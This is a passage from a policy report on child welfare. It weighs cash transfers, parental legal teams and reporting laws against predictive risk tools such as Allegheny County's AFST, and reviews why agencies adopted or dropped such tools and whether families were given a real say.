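A second test comes from Alaska, where every resident, including children, can receive a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth, which has averaged about $1,600. A child born in December qualifies for a first payment at about 10 months old, but a child born in January waits until about 22 months. The amount also changes from year to year. Bullinger, Packham and Raissian used both differences in *Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect* to study children born between 2009 and 2018 whose mothers had answered a state survey.

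An extra $1,000 early in a child's life reduced the child's chance of being referred to CPS by age three by 1.3 percentage points, or 8%. Referrals for neglect fell by 10% and those for physical abuse by 18%. Families who received more money were also less likely to move, and their children were more likely to still live with their mothers. Bullinger and colleagues suggest that the money made homes more stable and less stressful. They found little sign that it worked through better access to health care or childcare.

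In both studies, money may only have hidden families from people who would report them. The fall in physical abuse referrals in Alaska is some evidence against this, because a parent can't prevent a beating just by buying food. In California the largest fall was in foster care, which agencies reserve for serious cases. But caseworkers may also be less willing to remove a child from a family that can pay its rent, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

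The effects are real but modest. On Rittenhouse's figures, giving $1,000 to each of 1,000 low-income families with a first baby would cost $1 million and prevent about eight referrals by the time the children turned three. On the Alaska figures, the same sum would keep about 13 children from being referred. That is a high price if the only aim is to reduce referrals. But the families would also have the money, and Rittenhouse estimates that each $1,000 could return up to $3,094 in long-term benefits. This estimate depends on earlier estimates of the lifetime cost of maltreatment, which is hard to calculate.

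### Payments whose effects faded or didn't appear

In *Short-Term Effects of Tax Credits on Rates of Child Maltreatment Reports*, Kovski, Hill and colleagues (2022) compared weekly tax refunds with child maltreatment reports in 48 states and the District of Columbia. Rittenhouse describes their results as suggestive evidence that reports fall in the month after families receive refunds.

The effect of monthly payments may be much shorter. Bullinger and Boy studied the temporary child tax credit that the federal government paid in six monthly installments in 2021. Abuse and neglect cases fell after each payment but returned to roughly their earlier level within four days, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The reductions were larger in the last three months, so regular payments may have had some cumulative benefit. A four-day drop is consistent with payments relieving an immediate crisis,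 such as running out of food, but it is hard to reconcile with the lasting effects in California unless a large sum at the right time has a lasting effect that smaller payments don't.

Among California children with Black mothers, the extra income substantially reduced time in foster care but had no effect on referrals. Rittenhouse thinks the children's lives improved in ways that people who make reports didn't notice. If so, cash alone won't do much to narrow the racial gap in hotline referrals.

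The best-known trial of cash for new mothers, Baby's First Years, randomly assigned 1,000 low-income mothers to receive either $333 or $20 a month. Early on, mothers who received the larger amount spent more money on items such as books and diapers, and more time reading to and playing with their babies. They didn't work significantly less or use more drugs or alcohol. But Noble and colleagues reported in 2025 that the larger payments had no significant effect on the main measures of the children's development at age four. Those measures included language and behavior but not maltreatment, so the trial doesn't contradict the Alaska study, though it does make it harder to assume that a few hundred dollars a month will greatly improve a child's life.

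Cash can also have unwanted effects. Bullinger and colleagues cite research showing that crimes related to substance abuse rise in Alaska just after the dividend arrives, while property crimes fall. Their own results suggest that the benefits to young children outweigh any such harm on average, but the money could still have made things worse for some families.

All this evidence concerns money that parents received without CPS involvement. A county that paid families only after somebody reported them might get different results. Parents might see the payment as a trap, and some might welcome a report. Paying all low-income parents of newborns would be safer, but many of those families would never have been reported.

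### A legal team for parents

Giving a family money can prevent a report, but a parent whose child is already in foster care has to persuade a judge to return the child. These parents often have a court-appointed lawyer who works alone and has little time to help with the problems that led to the removal. If a judge won't return a woman's son until she finds night-time childcare, for example, a social worker can help her find it while the lawyer argues that she is trying.

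New York City assigns some parents to nonprofit law offices, where a lawyer works with a social worker and a parent advocate, who has often been through the child welfare system. Other parents get a lawyer from a panel of independent attorneys. *Effects of an Interdisciplinary Approach to Parental Representation in Child Welfare* (Gerber et al., 2019) matched similar families from each group and followed them for four years after the city filed a case.

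The children were equally likely to enter foster care whichever kind of lawyer their parents had. But those whose parents had a team spent an average of 118 fewer days there, and were no more likely to be the subject of another confirmed report. This is an impressive result, because there was no sign that the shorter stays made children less safe. However, the city didn't assign families at random, and matching can't rule out differences that the records don't show. The study also tested the team as a whole, so it can't show how much any one part of it, such as the parent advocate, contributed.

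These results have helped build support for better representation. Since 2019 the federal government has let states claim back part of the cost of lawyers for parents in foster care cases, and in 2024 it made this policy a formal regulation. States still have to pay the rest, and paying for more lawyers doesn't guarantee that they'll work in teams.

Allegheny County courts postponed 20% of child welfare hearings in 2024, up from 11% in 2018. Difficulties with parents' legal representation caused 13% of the postponements, up from 8% in 2018. Together, these figures suggest that such difficulties delayed about 2.6% of all hearings in 2024, roughly three times the 2018 share. One cause is that the county's usual law office represents only one parent in each family, so the other needs a separate lawyer. In its 2025 plan, the county said it had chosen an organization to provide those lawyers.

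This kind of legal team can't replace a screening tool, because it usually starts work long after the hotline call. Parents might benefit from advice during the investigation, before the agency goes to court, but the New York study doesn't show how much.

### Who has to report, and who can stay anonymous

A screening tool can't prevent biased reporting because it is used only after a referral arrives. Black children in Allegheny County were 4.2 times as likely as white children to be referred in 2024, and the county's DHS finds a larger racial gap in referrals than at any later stage. Part of this gap may reflect differences in need, but participants had good reason to look at reporting law as well as screeners.

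Some states require all adults to report suspected maltreatment, not just certain professionals. States could narrow their reporting laws by requiring fewer people to report or by changing what they must report. California did the latter in 2023 by limiting its definition of general neglect to cases with a substantial risk of serious harm and excluding cases of poverty alone. Under a rule like this, people wouldn't have to make a report just because a child's clothes were dirty, but they might have to if a seven-year-old was alone every night.

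Wider duties to report don't necessarily uncover more abuse. In *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse*, Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017) found no higher rate of confirmed physical abuse in states that require everyone to report. This is useful evidence against extending the duty to all adults, but it is much less relevant to removing the duty from teachers or doctors, who see children regularly and may notice an injury that a neighbor would miss.

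Some participants also wanted to end anonymous reports. An agency that accepts only confidential reports knows who called but doesn't tell the family, so it can call back with questions and identify a vengeful former partner who makes repeated false reports. Texas largely stopped accepting anonymous reports in September 2023. There seems to be no good study of how this has affected children's safety. Parent advocates in New York have campaigned for a law that would require the state to collect data on the people who make reports.

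The main objection to these changes is that an agency can't help a child it never hears about. A grandmother who fears her violent son-in-law may not call if she has to give her name, even if the agency promises not to reveal it. A teacher who is no longer required to report may decide to wait. Child abuse often happens where no other adult can see it, so a single call could be the only chance to stop it.

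The pandemic reduced reports without any change in the law. Allegheny County's referrals fell by 22%, from 17,590 in the last full year before the pandemic to 13,673 in 2020–21. The county says foster care entries also fell at first because teachers and other reporters saw less of children. These declines fit both the explanation that critics of CPS could give, that many removals had been unnecessary, and the one its defenders could give, that children were trapped in dangerous homes. Researchers trying to choose between them would need evidence from outside CPS, such as hospital records, and would have to separate the effect of fewer reports from the effects of closed clinics, lost jobs and emergency aid.

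A county can also reduce its involvement with families without a new law. Allegheny County opened a case after more than 40% of its investigations of less serious allegations in early 2017, but after about 13% in 2024–25. The number of open cases fell by about half between January 2020 and July 2024. Families whose investigations did not lead to a case still had to go through the investigation, which a change in reporting law might have spared some of them.

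### The deadline for getting a child back

The Adoption and Safe Families Act generally requires an agency to ask a court to end a parent's rights once the child has been in foster care for 15 of the previous 22 months. Exceptions include cases where the child lives with a relative or the agency hasn't provided the services the family needed. The law remains in force despite a campaign to repeal it.

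Congress wanted to stop children from spending years in foster care while their parents made little progress. Adoptions from foster care rose sharply after 1997, but they were already rising, and other policies also encouraged them. The increase therefore doesn't show how many children benefited from the deadline, or how many lost parents who could have cared for them if given more time.

Critics argue that the deadline punishes parents for delays they can't control. A mother might wait three months for a place in drug treatment and another two for a postponed hearing, leaving her only ten months to show that she can care for her child. Better legal representation could therefore help parents even if the law doesn't change.

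Opponents of repeal can also cite figures from Allegheny County. Among children who left foster care in 2023, 15% of those who went back to their families were in care again within a year, compared with 1% of those who went to a permanent legal guardian and none of those who were adopted. These groups aren't directly comparable, because a child who goes home returns to the place where the original problem occurred. But the figures show why a court might hesitate to send a child home.

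The deadline doesn't guarantee a quick adoption either. In 2024, children in the county who were adopted had spent an average of 1,066 days in foster care, compared with 358 days for those who returned to their families. Repealing the deadline could leave some children waiting longer. A narrower change could pause it while a parent waits for treatment or a hearing. This would address the critics' strongest complaint and keep a limit for other cases.

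### What the tool's money could buy

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services puts the total cost of Version 1 of the AFST at $1,185,424. Of this, $500,000 went to the university team for designing the model, $280,000 to the consulting firm Deloitte for technology, and $405,424 to outside evaluations. These figures differ a little from the $1 million or more that Stapleton and colleagues say went to the tool's developers.

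Allegheny County expects to receive $335 million in 2026–27 for services to children and families, including juvenile probation. The county received 16,659 referrals and investigated 5,578 families in 2024–25. Allegheny County's job posting *County Caseworker 1* (2026) lists a starting salary of $47,752. Pension contributions and payroll taxes raise the cost to about $56,700. The table uses $75,000 per caseworker to allow for health insurance and other costs.

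| Comparison | What $1,185,424 amounts to |
|---|---|
| The expected 2026–27 budget | 0.35%, or about 31 hours of spending |
| New caseworkers at $75,000 each | About 16 for one year |
| Cash for each referral in 2024–25 | $71 |
| Cash for each family investigated in 2024–25 | $213 |
| The county's most intensive placement, at $1,891 a day | About 21 months for one child |

The comparison is rough, because the county paid for Version 1 years ago and has since replaced it. The total also leaves out some continuing costs, including training and the data entry specialists that Stapleton and colleagues say the county hired to support the tool. But even if the true cost were three times as high, it would be a one-time cost of only about $213 per referral.

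The tool's cost is closer to that of extra hotline staff. Spending another hour on each referral would take about nine more screeners, who would cost about $675,000 a year at the same assumed rate. Version 1's entire cost would have paid for them for less than two years, so at first a county could spend the same money on either. Over a longer period the tool is probably much cheaper, since Larimer County pays only $15,000 a year to keep its own running.

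Giving families cash would cost far more than canceling the AFST would save. Giving $1,000 to every family the county investigates would cost about $5.6 million a year, or 1.7% of the expected budget. Giving $1,000 for every referral would cost $16.7 million, or 5%. Each payment would cover less than one month's rent for a typical two-bedroom apartment in the Pittsburgh area, which was $1,280 in 2025 according to federal estimates.

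To give out cash on that scale, the county would have to take money from other services or spend less on foster care. It already spends a good deal on keeping families together. Figures from Allegheny County DHS (2025) imply that in 2023–24 about 41% of the fund went to contracted services other than placement, such as counseling and help at home.

The county argues that prevention saves money. In 2024–25 it spent an average of $3,601 per family on intensive case management through Hello Baby, compared with $23,858 per family with a child of the same age in foster care. But most Hello Baby families would never have had a child removed. Serving 100 families costs $360,100, so at these prices the program would have to prevent about 15 placements to pay for itself. Before the program began, only about 20 in 100 of the very highest-scoring children were removed, and the first evaluation found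 no change in placements. The program may still be worth its cost if it helps families in other ways or prevents a few very long stays in foster care.

Funding rules also limit how the county can spend any savings. It can't use federal foster care prevention money to help families with rent or household goods, because such help isn't on the federal list of approved programs. The county has asked Pennsylvania to press for a change and to consider paying for more research on whether this help works.

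## How agencies came to adopt, keep or drop the tools

The federal government does not let Allegheny County spend foster care prevention money on a family's rent, but it now pays states to test predictive models. Over the past decade, officials in several countries have adopted, defended or dropped such tools, only sometimes because of their accuracy.

It isn't clear how many agencies have used predictive risk tools. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) reports that at least 26 jurisdictions have considered or used them, citing *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, an ACLU report by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues (2021). But only a handful of US agencies have adopted predictive models, according to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* Both can be true if many agencies considered a model but didn't adopt it. Erin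 Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, told StateScoop that states hesitate because they fear their data are too poor.

### Allegheny County

Allegheny County invited proposals for a predictive tool in 2014 and chose Vaithianathan's team. While the team worked on the tool, the county held public meetings and commissioned an ethical review, and it later published its methods. Families and advocates could comment on how the tool would work, but by then the county was already paying for it. The department's leaders made the final decision to launch it in August 2016.

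The ethical reviewers, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, accepted that a tool built on the county's existing data would rate Black children as higher risk than white children. They thought this was less troubling than in a system meant to punish people, because a high score would lead to a closer look at the family and an offer of help. In *Data and Automation in the Family Policing System* (2026), Glaberson, a Georgetown Law researcher who used to defend parents in court, objects that this is a value judgment about CPS. The objection is a good one. The workshop participant who lost her child after calling a domestic violence hotline would be unlikely to describe her investigation as help. The reviewers' argument depended on investigations benefiting high-scoring families, and nobody had evidence of that in 2016.

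The strongest public challenge came from an Associated Press investigation published in April 2022, which the Pulitzer Center also carried. Critics told its reporters that the tool gave data collected mostly about poor people too much influence over families' lives. Dalton replied that nobody should have to make around 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information."

In 2023 the US Justice Department was reportedly examining the tool, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). The county responded that the evidence suggested the tool had reduced racial disparities, and that staff made the final decisions. The department does not appear to have published any findings, and the county still uses the tool.

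The county's openness has helped its critics, since the ACLU used model weights supplied by the county in its 2023 audit. It has also helped the county, which can answer critics with published methods and outside evaluations. Openness can't fully explain why the county has kept its tool, because New York City has kept its models while revealing much less.

### New York City

In 2016 the White House's chief data scientist asked Gladys Carrión, who ran New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS), what she thought of using predictive analytics there. "It scares the hell out of me," she said (Abdurahman, 2021, *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk*). Carrión feared that the agency would draw in more Black and brown families in the name of helping them. She resigned later that year, after the killing of Zymere Perkins, a six-year-old whose family ACS had dealt with several times.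 Her successor, David Hansell, came from the consulting firm KPMG, where he had led a team that helped ACS combine its data.

ACS started using one model in 2017, to monitor families receiving preventive services, and another in 2018, to find the cases with the highest risk of severe harm. It built both itself, with help from academic consultants. Washington links the models to the deaths of two children, but also cites a May 2016 letter about building capacity for predictive modeling, written four months before Perkins died. His death therefore probably didn't prompt the plan, though it may have sped it up.

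Allegheny County uses its scores to help decide which reports to investigate. New York State law requires New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) to investigate the reports it receives, so a low score can't spare a family an investigation. ACS uses its scores to decide how closely to monitor an investigation and whether a family seems ready to leave preventive services. It also uses them to evaluate the organizations it pays to provide those services.

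In December 2019 ACS received a records request for its documents on predictive analytics, including how it bought, paid for and used the technology. Nine months later it released three heavily redacted documents. It refused to hand over the algorithm, citing an exemption for records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. Parents can't change having been abused as children or previously investigated, so even a reasonable worry that abusive parents would learn to lower their scores is a poor reason for an agency to hide which kinds of data it uses.

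The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) gave more details in May 2025. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), which summarizes the investigation, reports that the severe-harm model uses 279 variables, including the mother's age and the family's neighborhood. One variable records whether a parent is "unable/unwilling" to meet a child's basic needs, without distinguishing inability from unwillingness.

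Basic facts about ACS's models remain uncertain. The Markup found that ACS based the severe-harm model on cases from 2013 and 2014, while Washington reports that ACS trained its first two models on cases from 2009 to 2017. EFF, a digital rights group, complains that nobody outside ACS knows how many cases it analyzed or how well it tested the model.

Parents and their lawyers know even less about the tool. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, confirms that ACS does not disclose the tool in the evidence it gives the organization's lawyers. Washington interviewed 13 Black parents who had been through the system, and only two knew that ACS used algorithms. Thirteen parents are too few to represent a city with about 60,000 investigations a year, but it is hard to see how most parents would have found out.

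ACS argues that the models don't need public oversight because they only choose cases for staff to review, and people make the final decisions. This review could catch an investigator's mistake, including one that would harm the parents, but it could also prolong an investigation without the parents knowing why.

ACS's own technical audit of the severe-harm model found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups," which ACS attributed partly to real differences between groups and partly to bias. ACS has kept the model, and by 2026 the agency had six algorithms.

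### Tools that officials stopped

The table covers six tools or plans that officials dropped or postponed. The Ramsey County plan concerned school students and juvenile justice, not child protection.

| Place and year | Who proposed it | Who stopped it | What they used afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2015 | Social development officials | The minister | Existing practice |
| Los Angeles County, 2017 | The county agency and a software company | County officials | A different model, from 2021 |
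| Illinois, 2017 | The state agency, under an earlier director | A new director | Existing safety assessments |
| Ramsey County, Minnesota, 2019 | The county, the city of St. Paul and its school district | The same three bodies | No shared risk flags |
| Oregon, 2022 | The state agency | The state agency | Structured Decision Making |
| Japan, 2025 | The national children's agency | The same agency | Staff judgment |

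Vaithianathan's team built New Zealand's model before it built the AFST. Officials planned to score newborns and wait two years to see whether the predictions came true. The minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study in 2015 and wrote on the proposal that children were "not lab rats." She objected because officials would know which babies the model considered at risk and do nothing about it, not because of evidence that the model was inaccurate. Developers can avoid her objection by testing a model on old records, although that doesn't show how well it works on new cases.

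Los Angeles County tested a model from the company SAS on past cases. The model gave its highest scores to 171 children who later died, were seriously injured or suffered a similar event, and to 3,829 who didn't. About 96% of its warnings were therefore false alarms, so an agency that acted on them would have treated more than 20 families as dangerous for every one in which a child came to serious harm. By comparison, a little over half of the AFST's high-risk labels were false alarms. Part of the difference is that the SAS model tried to predict much rarer events than foster care.

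The county dropped that model in 2017 and began piloting a different one in 2021, which helps supervisors oversee investigations. It has since extended the new model to the whole county. Deaths and near-deaths fell by 23% and repeat referrals by about 20%, according to Brodsky (2026), in *Recognize*. Brodsky is an executive at FREOPP, which promotes these models, and describes the declines only as "associated with" the tool. The 23% is weak evidence by itself because child deaths are rare enough to vary a good deal from year to year.

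Illinois's child welfare agency used a program from Eckerd Connects, a Florida nonprofit, to flag children at risk of death or serious injury. The *Chicago Tribune* reported in December 2017 that the program had given more than 4,100 children at least a 90% chance of dying or being seriously injured. If those figures had been right, about 3,700 or more of them would have died or been badly hurt. The program had also failed to flag some children who did die. The agency's new director, Beverly Walker, ended the contract because the program wasn't predicting the bad cases.

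Japan's Children and Families Agency spent about 1 billion yen on a system to help staff decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. Before relying on it in real cases, the agency tested it on 100 past cases, and it produced questionable assessments in about 60 of them, the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported in March 2025. The agency postponed the launch.

Oregon's reasons for dropping its screening algorithm are harder to establish. In spring 2022, a few weeks after the Associated Press published its investigation of Allegheny County, Oregon told its hotline staff it would stop using the algorithm at the end of June. An agency official wrote that the replacement, Structured Decision Making, would reduce disparities. A spokesman said the algorithm wouldn't work with the new screening process. The timing suggests press coverage played a part, but Oregon didn't say so. In December 2025,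 StateScoop still listed Oregon among the states using predictive models, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 decision unless some part of the state later adopted another model.

Organized opposition helped end a data-sharing agreement in Ramsey County. The county, St. Paul and the city's school district agreed in 2018 to share data to identify students at risk of later trouble with the law. Parents, teachers and community groups feared that the data would be used to mark children of color as future criminals, and they formed a coalition against what they called the "cradle to prison algorithm." The three governments dissolved the agreement in early 2019, before the system had flagged any students.

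### The British debate

In England, a research organization called What Works for Children's Social Care reported in 2020 on predictive models it had built with data from four local authorities. None of the models met the standard the researchers had set in advance, and on average they missed about four in five of the children at risk. This may be partly because the authorities' datasets were much smaller than those used to build the Colorado tools.

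The British government is nonetheless supporting local authorities in using AI and other digital technology in children's social care. Bath, a family law barrister, assesses the government's approach in *Predictive AI in children's social care* and calls for a pause before authorities go ahead with predictive systems. The 2020 results are a good reason to test any new model on local records first, but they have little bearing on other uses of AI, such as software that writes up a social worker's notes.

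### What made the difference

Evidence of poor accuracy contributed to the decisions in Los Angeles, Illinois and Japan, and in each case a nonspecialist could easily understand the failure. A tool with an AUC of 0.76 also makes many mistakes, but they are spread over thousands of families, and the press reports few of them.

A child's death can lead an agency to expand its use of predictive tools or to drop them. New York City expanded its use of prediction after children died in families it already knew. Illinois abandoned its program partly because it had missed children who died. In both places a new leader took over at about the same time, and new leaders can more easily drop a predecessor's project or start their own.

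Press investigations made the tools harder to hide but didn't reliably end their use. Allegheny County and New York City kept their models after severe criticism, while Oregon dropped its tool when most of the critical coverage was about another place. Agencies may find it easier to give up a tool when they have a replacement ready, as Oregon did.

Of these six decisions, only Ramsey County's can fairly be credited to parents. Parents elsewhere may have had unrecorded influence, but the known reasons for the other decisions came from officials, test results and perhaps reporters. Ramsey County's opponents also had the advantages of acting before the system was running and having three elected bodies to lobby. Most parents whom CPS investigates face a tool already in use, and they may be afraid to criticize the agency while it is deciding about their children.

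### The federal push

In November 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (2025), an executive order on foster care. It directs the health department to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI for three purposes, which don't include hotline screening: recruiting and keeping foster carers, matching children with them, and allocating federal money.

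ACF, which is part of the health department, went further in a March 2026 brief that recommends predictive models for almost every stage of a case. The recommended uses include screening hotline calls, overseeing investigations, monitoring children who remain at home, and assigning staff according to risk. When ACF (2026) announced grants for such models that May, it said the executive order directed the use of technology "to improve outcomes for children and families," which is much broader than the order's wording.

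ACF drew on a roundtable it had held in December 2025. (The grant announcement dates both the roundtable and the brief a year too early.) Representatives of 21 state and local agencies attended, and only four of the states involved had counties that used predictive models. ACF describes the participants as child welfare directors, researchers and advocates. Some of the advocates may have been parents, but ACF doesn't mention any.

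The agency took more care to involve young people in another project under the same order. Current and former foster youth helped "at every stage of development" of a website for young people leaving care, according to a progress report from ACF (2026). The agency evidently knows how to consult people with experience of the system, so it could have invited parents to discuss the models too.

In August 2026 ACF chose ten of 21 applications for grants totaling $6 million, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) gives the official list of winners: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each receives about $600,000, about half of what Allegheny County spent on the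 first version of the AFST, for a three-year project that was due to begin on September 30. Some winners plan to use models at the hotline, while others want to improve foster placements or reduce paperwork.

A larger sum may come from ordinary federal funding. The federal Administration for Children and Families will pay half of a state's qualifying costs for predictive modeling, with no fixed limit, so a state that spends $1 million could get $500,000 back. New federal guidance suggests that states may be able to include these costs in projects to modernize their computer systems, according to *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) by Mathematica, a research company that sells this kind of work to agencies. These subsidies make a model cheaper for a state relative to help it must pay for alone, even if the model isn't the better use of public money.

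Idaho planned a pilot for January 2026 and has since introduced a model statewide, for both hotline screening and the supervision of investigations. California's Child Welfare Council was only tracking the federal interest as of December 2025, according to its *December 2025 Child Welfare Council Meeting* (2025). At that meeting, the council also discussed moving from mandated reporting toward "community supporting," which is much closer to what the workshop participants wanted.

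Arizona has used prediction without giving its hotline staff scores for families. Mathematica helped the state model how different responses to reports might affect families, and community advisory councils gave input. The state then directed prevention and treatment toward newborns exposed to drugs and families experiencing domestic violence. This resembles the participants' idea of using data to examine the agency, although the state still chose the questions.

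Supporters of the federal plan sometimes claim more than the trials have shown. Brodsky writes that evaluations of the Colorado tools found reduced racial disparities, but Grimon and Mills no longer report a significant reduction in Larimer County. Linda Spears, head of the Child Welfare League of America, is more cautious, telling Route Fifty that a model can be useful but "will not fix all of the things that contribute to poor decisionmaking," especially during a workforce crisis.

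On June 4, 2026, a week after ACF announced the grants, critics at Georgetown Law's privacy center and two children's rights groups held a conference that included people with personal experience of the child welfare system. Glaberson told attendees that the administration was paying for prediction while cutting funds that support families. She urged them to ask what problem a tool is meant to solve, and whether the same money could address that problem directly.

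The grant terms leave families little room to question whether a state should use a predictive model at all. In *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), ACF expects winners to engage families and community members in "design and oversight," but it also requires every winner to design, implement and test a predictive strategy. Families could persuade a state to leave out jail records or to use the model for staffing instead of screening. If they persuaded it not to use a model, the state would presumably have to give up the grant.

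The terms also bar winners from spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, as far as the law allows. ACF doesn't explain whether the ban covers comparing a model's errors for Black and white families. A cautious state might skip the comparison or pay for it separately, though it is among the first things both critics and developers would want to see.

Indiana's announcement gives some idea of how consultation may work in practice. The Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) lists five uses for the money, including "engaging communities and stakeholders in implementation." The list repeats ACF's own almost word for word. Indiana promises a model suited to local needs but hasn't said which decision the model will inform, or whether any parents asked for one.

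## Giving affected people a say over whether a tool is built

Indiana plans to involve communities in implementing a model it has already decided to build. Participatory design, which means designing a system with the people who will use it or be subject to it, began with a more ambitious aim. In the 1970s, researchers in Scandinavia set out to give workers more power over the technology they used on the job. Stapleton and colleagues quote one of them, Pelle Ehn, who wrote that the researchers "deliberately made the choice of siding with workers and their organisations."

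Child protection doesn't fit this model neatly. A workplace dispute has an employer on one side and employees on the other. CPS caseworkers have little say over their technology but much power over families. The interests of parents and children can also conflict, so a researcher who wants to side with the weaker party first has to decide who that is.

### Arnstein's ladder and the two workshop studies

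*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power they give people. Its examples come from three US federal programs, on urban renewal, poverty and run-down city neighborhoods.

| Rung, from the top | Arnstein's label | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen control and delegated power | Citizen power | Run the program or hold most of the seats |
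| Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate with officials |
| Placation | Tokenism | Advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| Consultation | Tokenism | Give opinions that officials may ignore |
| Informing | Tokenism | Receive information, often too late to change much |
| Therapy and manipulation | Nonparticipation | Nothing that affects the decision |

Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, but used it to argue that participation without any transfer of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless."

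The workshops that Brown and colleagues held with a CPS agency were a form of consultation. Participants' comments could reach people able to act on them, but participants had no power to stop the model.

Stapleton and colleagues place their study higher on Arnstein's ladder because they asked whether such models should exist at all. They concede that it may have transferred less power, since no agency had any reason to listen. That concession matters more than the breadth of their question because Arnstein ranked participation by how much power people had.

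| Workshops | People | Could they reject the tool in principle? | Could anyone present act on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 83 | No | Yes |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 35 | Yes | No |

Consulting more people would not have fixed either problem. If Brown and colleagues had heard from 8,300 people, the agency would have known more about how to design and present its model, but the participants still couldn't have rejected it. Every agency could likewise have kept its model even if 3,500 people had told Stapleton and colleagues that the models should be scrapped. A larger sample helps estimate what parents think more accurately, but a panel of nine people with the authority to refuse a contract would have more influence than either group.

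### Which decisions people get to influence

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) treat "what is on the table" as a separate question from how much power participants have, because power over a trivial decision is worth little. They examined 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight asked them about the model itself, such as which data it should use. Eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, but none of the 80 let them rule out AI.

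That zero partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. They included only research that described designing an AI system, so a project whose participants persuaded the researchers not to use AI might not have qualified. Their selection criteria are less likely to explain the other figures. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only three projects involved community members throughout.

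People can also have a real vote and still be unable to say what they want. Robertson and Salehi's *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) studies San Francisco's school assignment system. Families ranked as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm matched children to places. Comparing the schools took time that many parents didn't have, and parents without a car couldn't realistically choose a distant school with no bus route. A council of African American parents wanted good programs in their own neighborhoods, but parents couldn't ask for a better local school by ranking the existing ones. In 2018 the district voted to redesign the system.

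California voters faced a similar problem with Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. They rejected it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that advocacy groups had warned of inaccurate and biased scores. The vote was a rare binding public decision against a risk tool, but voters who opposed both jailing people for being poor and scoring them by computer could not vote for a third option.

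Robertson and Salehi think agencies can keep asking people for their preferences, but they also want people to be able to discuss the options and help decide what those options are. A CPS agency would then let a parent answer a question about the design of a risk score by proposing more screeners.

### Participation as cover

An agency can also use consultation to make a settled decision look like a shared one. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing." They cite international development projects whose organizers used participation to overcome local resistance. They also cite cities that require public workshops before approving construction, where experts can ignore what people tell them and still get the permit.

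The federal grants for predictive models create a similar risk, since winners have to consult families about a project they must carry out anyway.

Sloane and colleagues also argue that people whose data train a model are already contributing work to it, and that developers should ask for their consent, let them opt out and pay them if they agree. Parents contribute in this way when their old case files are used to train child welfare models. But an opt-out would be hard to reconcile with child protection, because a dangerous parent could use it to hide a long case history.

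The paper is short and argues from examples, so it can't show how often officials use consultation to justify decisions they have already made. A simple check is to ask officials, before the first meeting, what participants could say to make them abandon the project. If the answer is "nothing," officials should tell participants that the meetings will cover only the details.

### When not to build

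Officials who are open to not building a tool need some basis for deciding. In a 2011 paper on when designers should not design technology, Eric Baumer and Six Silberman suggested asking whether a technology does more harm than good and whether an "equally viable low-tech or non-technological approach" could replace it. Stapleton and colleagues applied both tests to predictive models in child welfare. They concluded that agencies should not use the models at all, because their participants thought the models did more harm than good and proposed alternatives.

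That conclusion goes further than their evidence. The workshops showed that participants expected harm, but the later Larimer County trial suggests that a score can reduce injuries. It is also unclear whether the alternatives are "equally viable," since nobody has compared them directly with a score. The tests are still useful because they require an agency to justify building a tool, while most consultation begins after the agency has decided to build one.

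### The case for working with agencies

Agencies will keep building tools whether or not independent researchers help them. A researcher inside an agency may be able to change details that matter to families, such as whether the model uses juvenile probation records. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who work with agencies may have little choice about the question they ask, because the agency has already chosen an algorithm or has to use one.

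Some agency staff also want to involve families but don't know how. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2023), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of them leaders or developers, at three US agencies. At one agency, staff were unsure whom to contact and how to pay them, and one employee wanted meetings on evenings and weekends so that working people could attend. Another interviewee had watched "perfectly well-intentioned analysts" fail to understand what local people were telling them. One agency already got ethical advice on its tools from an outside committee that included parent advocates and people with experience of foster care. Even if outside critics demand such a committee, agency staff have to set it up and make sure their colleagues listen to it.

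These interviewees were probably more open to criticism than most officials, since only three of the 19 agencies the researchers approached took part. Even so, one said that letting the community help shape predictive models "still feels a little foreign." Some of the researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed argued that even two hours of participation is better than none. That is true if the participation changes something, but if it only lets an agency claim community support, parents might have been better off not being asked.

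Stapleton and colleagues recommend that researchers stay independent of agencies and work with parents' and workers' groups that can put pressure on those agencies. Opponents of Ramsey County's data-sharing plan won in much this way, although they had three elected bodies to lobby. If parents can't easily reach anyone who oversees a CPS agency, a researcher working inside the agency may achieve more.

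### Who speaks for the children

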